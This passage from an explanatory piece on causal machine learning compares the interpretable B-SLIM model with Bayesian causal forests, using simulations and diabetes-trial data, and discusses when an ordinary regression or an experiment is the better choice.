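The function μ(x), which predicts the outcome apart from the treatment's effect, is an ensemble of trees too complex for a person to read. The variable u indicates whether the person had the treatment. The treatment's effect, τ(x), is a linear formula with a coefficient for each covariate and each pair of covariates. The method shrinks these coefficients towards zero unless the data strongly support them.

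Including terms for pairs of variables solves one of the linear projection's problems. For the city's second programme, the formula 300 − 200o − 200g + 400og gives all four effects exactly, where *o* is 1 for people of 30 or over and *g* is 1 for good speakers. But a formula of this kind would still miss the peak at 45.

Balci and colleagues simulated data with 250 to 3,000 cases, repeating each setting 200 times. They compared B-SLIM with a Bayesian causal forest, which uses a second ensemble of trees for the treatment effect. The table shows typical errors in the CATE.

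| True effect | Cases | B-SLIM | Bayesian causal forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on one pair of covariates | 250 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Depends on one pair of covariates | 3,000 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gentle curve | 3,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Steep curve that levels off | 250 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Steep curve that levels off | 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The readable model is more accurate when its formula suits the effect, because it has less to learn from the same data. More data won't correct the error if the formula is wrong. With 3,000 cases and the steep curve, B-SLIM's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 42% of the time, compared with 95% for the forest. B-SLIM still ranked people slightly better than the forest did, so someone who only wanted to know who gains most could have used it safely.

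On a benchmark with 747 children and 100 sets of simulated outcomes, B-SLIM's average error was 1.74 and the Bayesian forest's was 1.72, though the Bayesian forest had the lower error in 75 of the 100 sets. An ordinary causal forest had an error of 4.21.

Balci and colleagues then trained both models on 5,018 patients from one randomised trial of the diabetes drug canagliflozin and tested them on 3,004 from another. The models' estimated effects had a correlation of 0.84, and B-SLIM predicted patients' outcomes better. According to its coefficients, the drug lowered blood sugar more in patients who started with higher levels, and less in older patients.

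B-SLIM's formula can still be long. With the 34 covariates of the schooling study, it would have 34 coefficients for single covariates and 561 for pairs, even if each covariate needed only one column. Most might be close to zero, but the method doesn't remove the small ones, so the analyst has to decide which coefficients to show the official.

With data from a randomised trial, researchers can choose between a readable model and a forest without knowing the true effects. Balci and colleagues suggest checking the predicted effects group by group on new patients, much as Athey and colleagues did in the student-aid trials. This test would show whether a forest should be the standard for judging simpler models. It wasn't possible in the schooling study, which had no randomised data.

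### When is an ordinary regression or an experiment better?

Suppose the city wants to know only whether its programme helps good speakers more than weak ones. It could randomly assign training among 1,600 residents, half of them good speakers, so that each combination of language and training has 400 people. It could then fit an ordinary regression with terms for training, language and their interaction. If earnings within each combination have a standard deviation of 400, the estimated difference of 200 would have a standard error of 40. The regression would have only four coefficients, and the city would have no nuisance models or forest to explain.

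Regression becomes less reliable when the city doesn't know which covariates matter. Testing 34 covariates one at a time at the 5% level would produce 1.7 false alarms on average if none of them mattered, and testing all 561 pairs would produce 28. Rehill and Biddle recommend causal machine learning when there is little theory about why effects vary, or when individual effects are valuable in themselves. The city could also combine the two methods by using a forest to search for promising groups and then testing one or two of them in a new experiment.

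Rehill and Biddle doubt that the forest is worth using if the analyst plans to reduce it to a few lines anyway. They point out that researchers already have readable methods that don't depend on recording every confounder, such as using an instrument or difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes change over time in treated and untreated groups. Both methods have their own assumptions, but a natural experiment may support those better than a survey supports the assumption that it recorded every confounder. A short tree distilled from the schooling forest would be easy to read but would still be biased if ambitious people stay in school longer.
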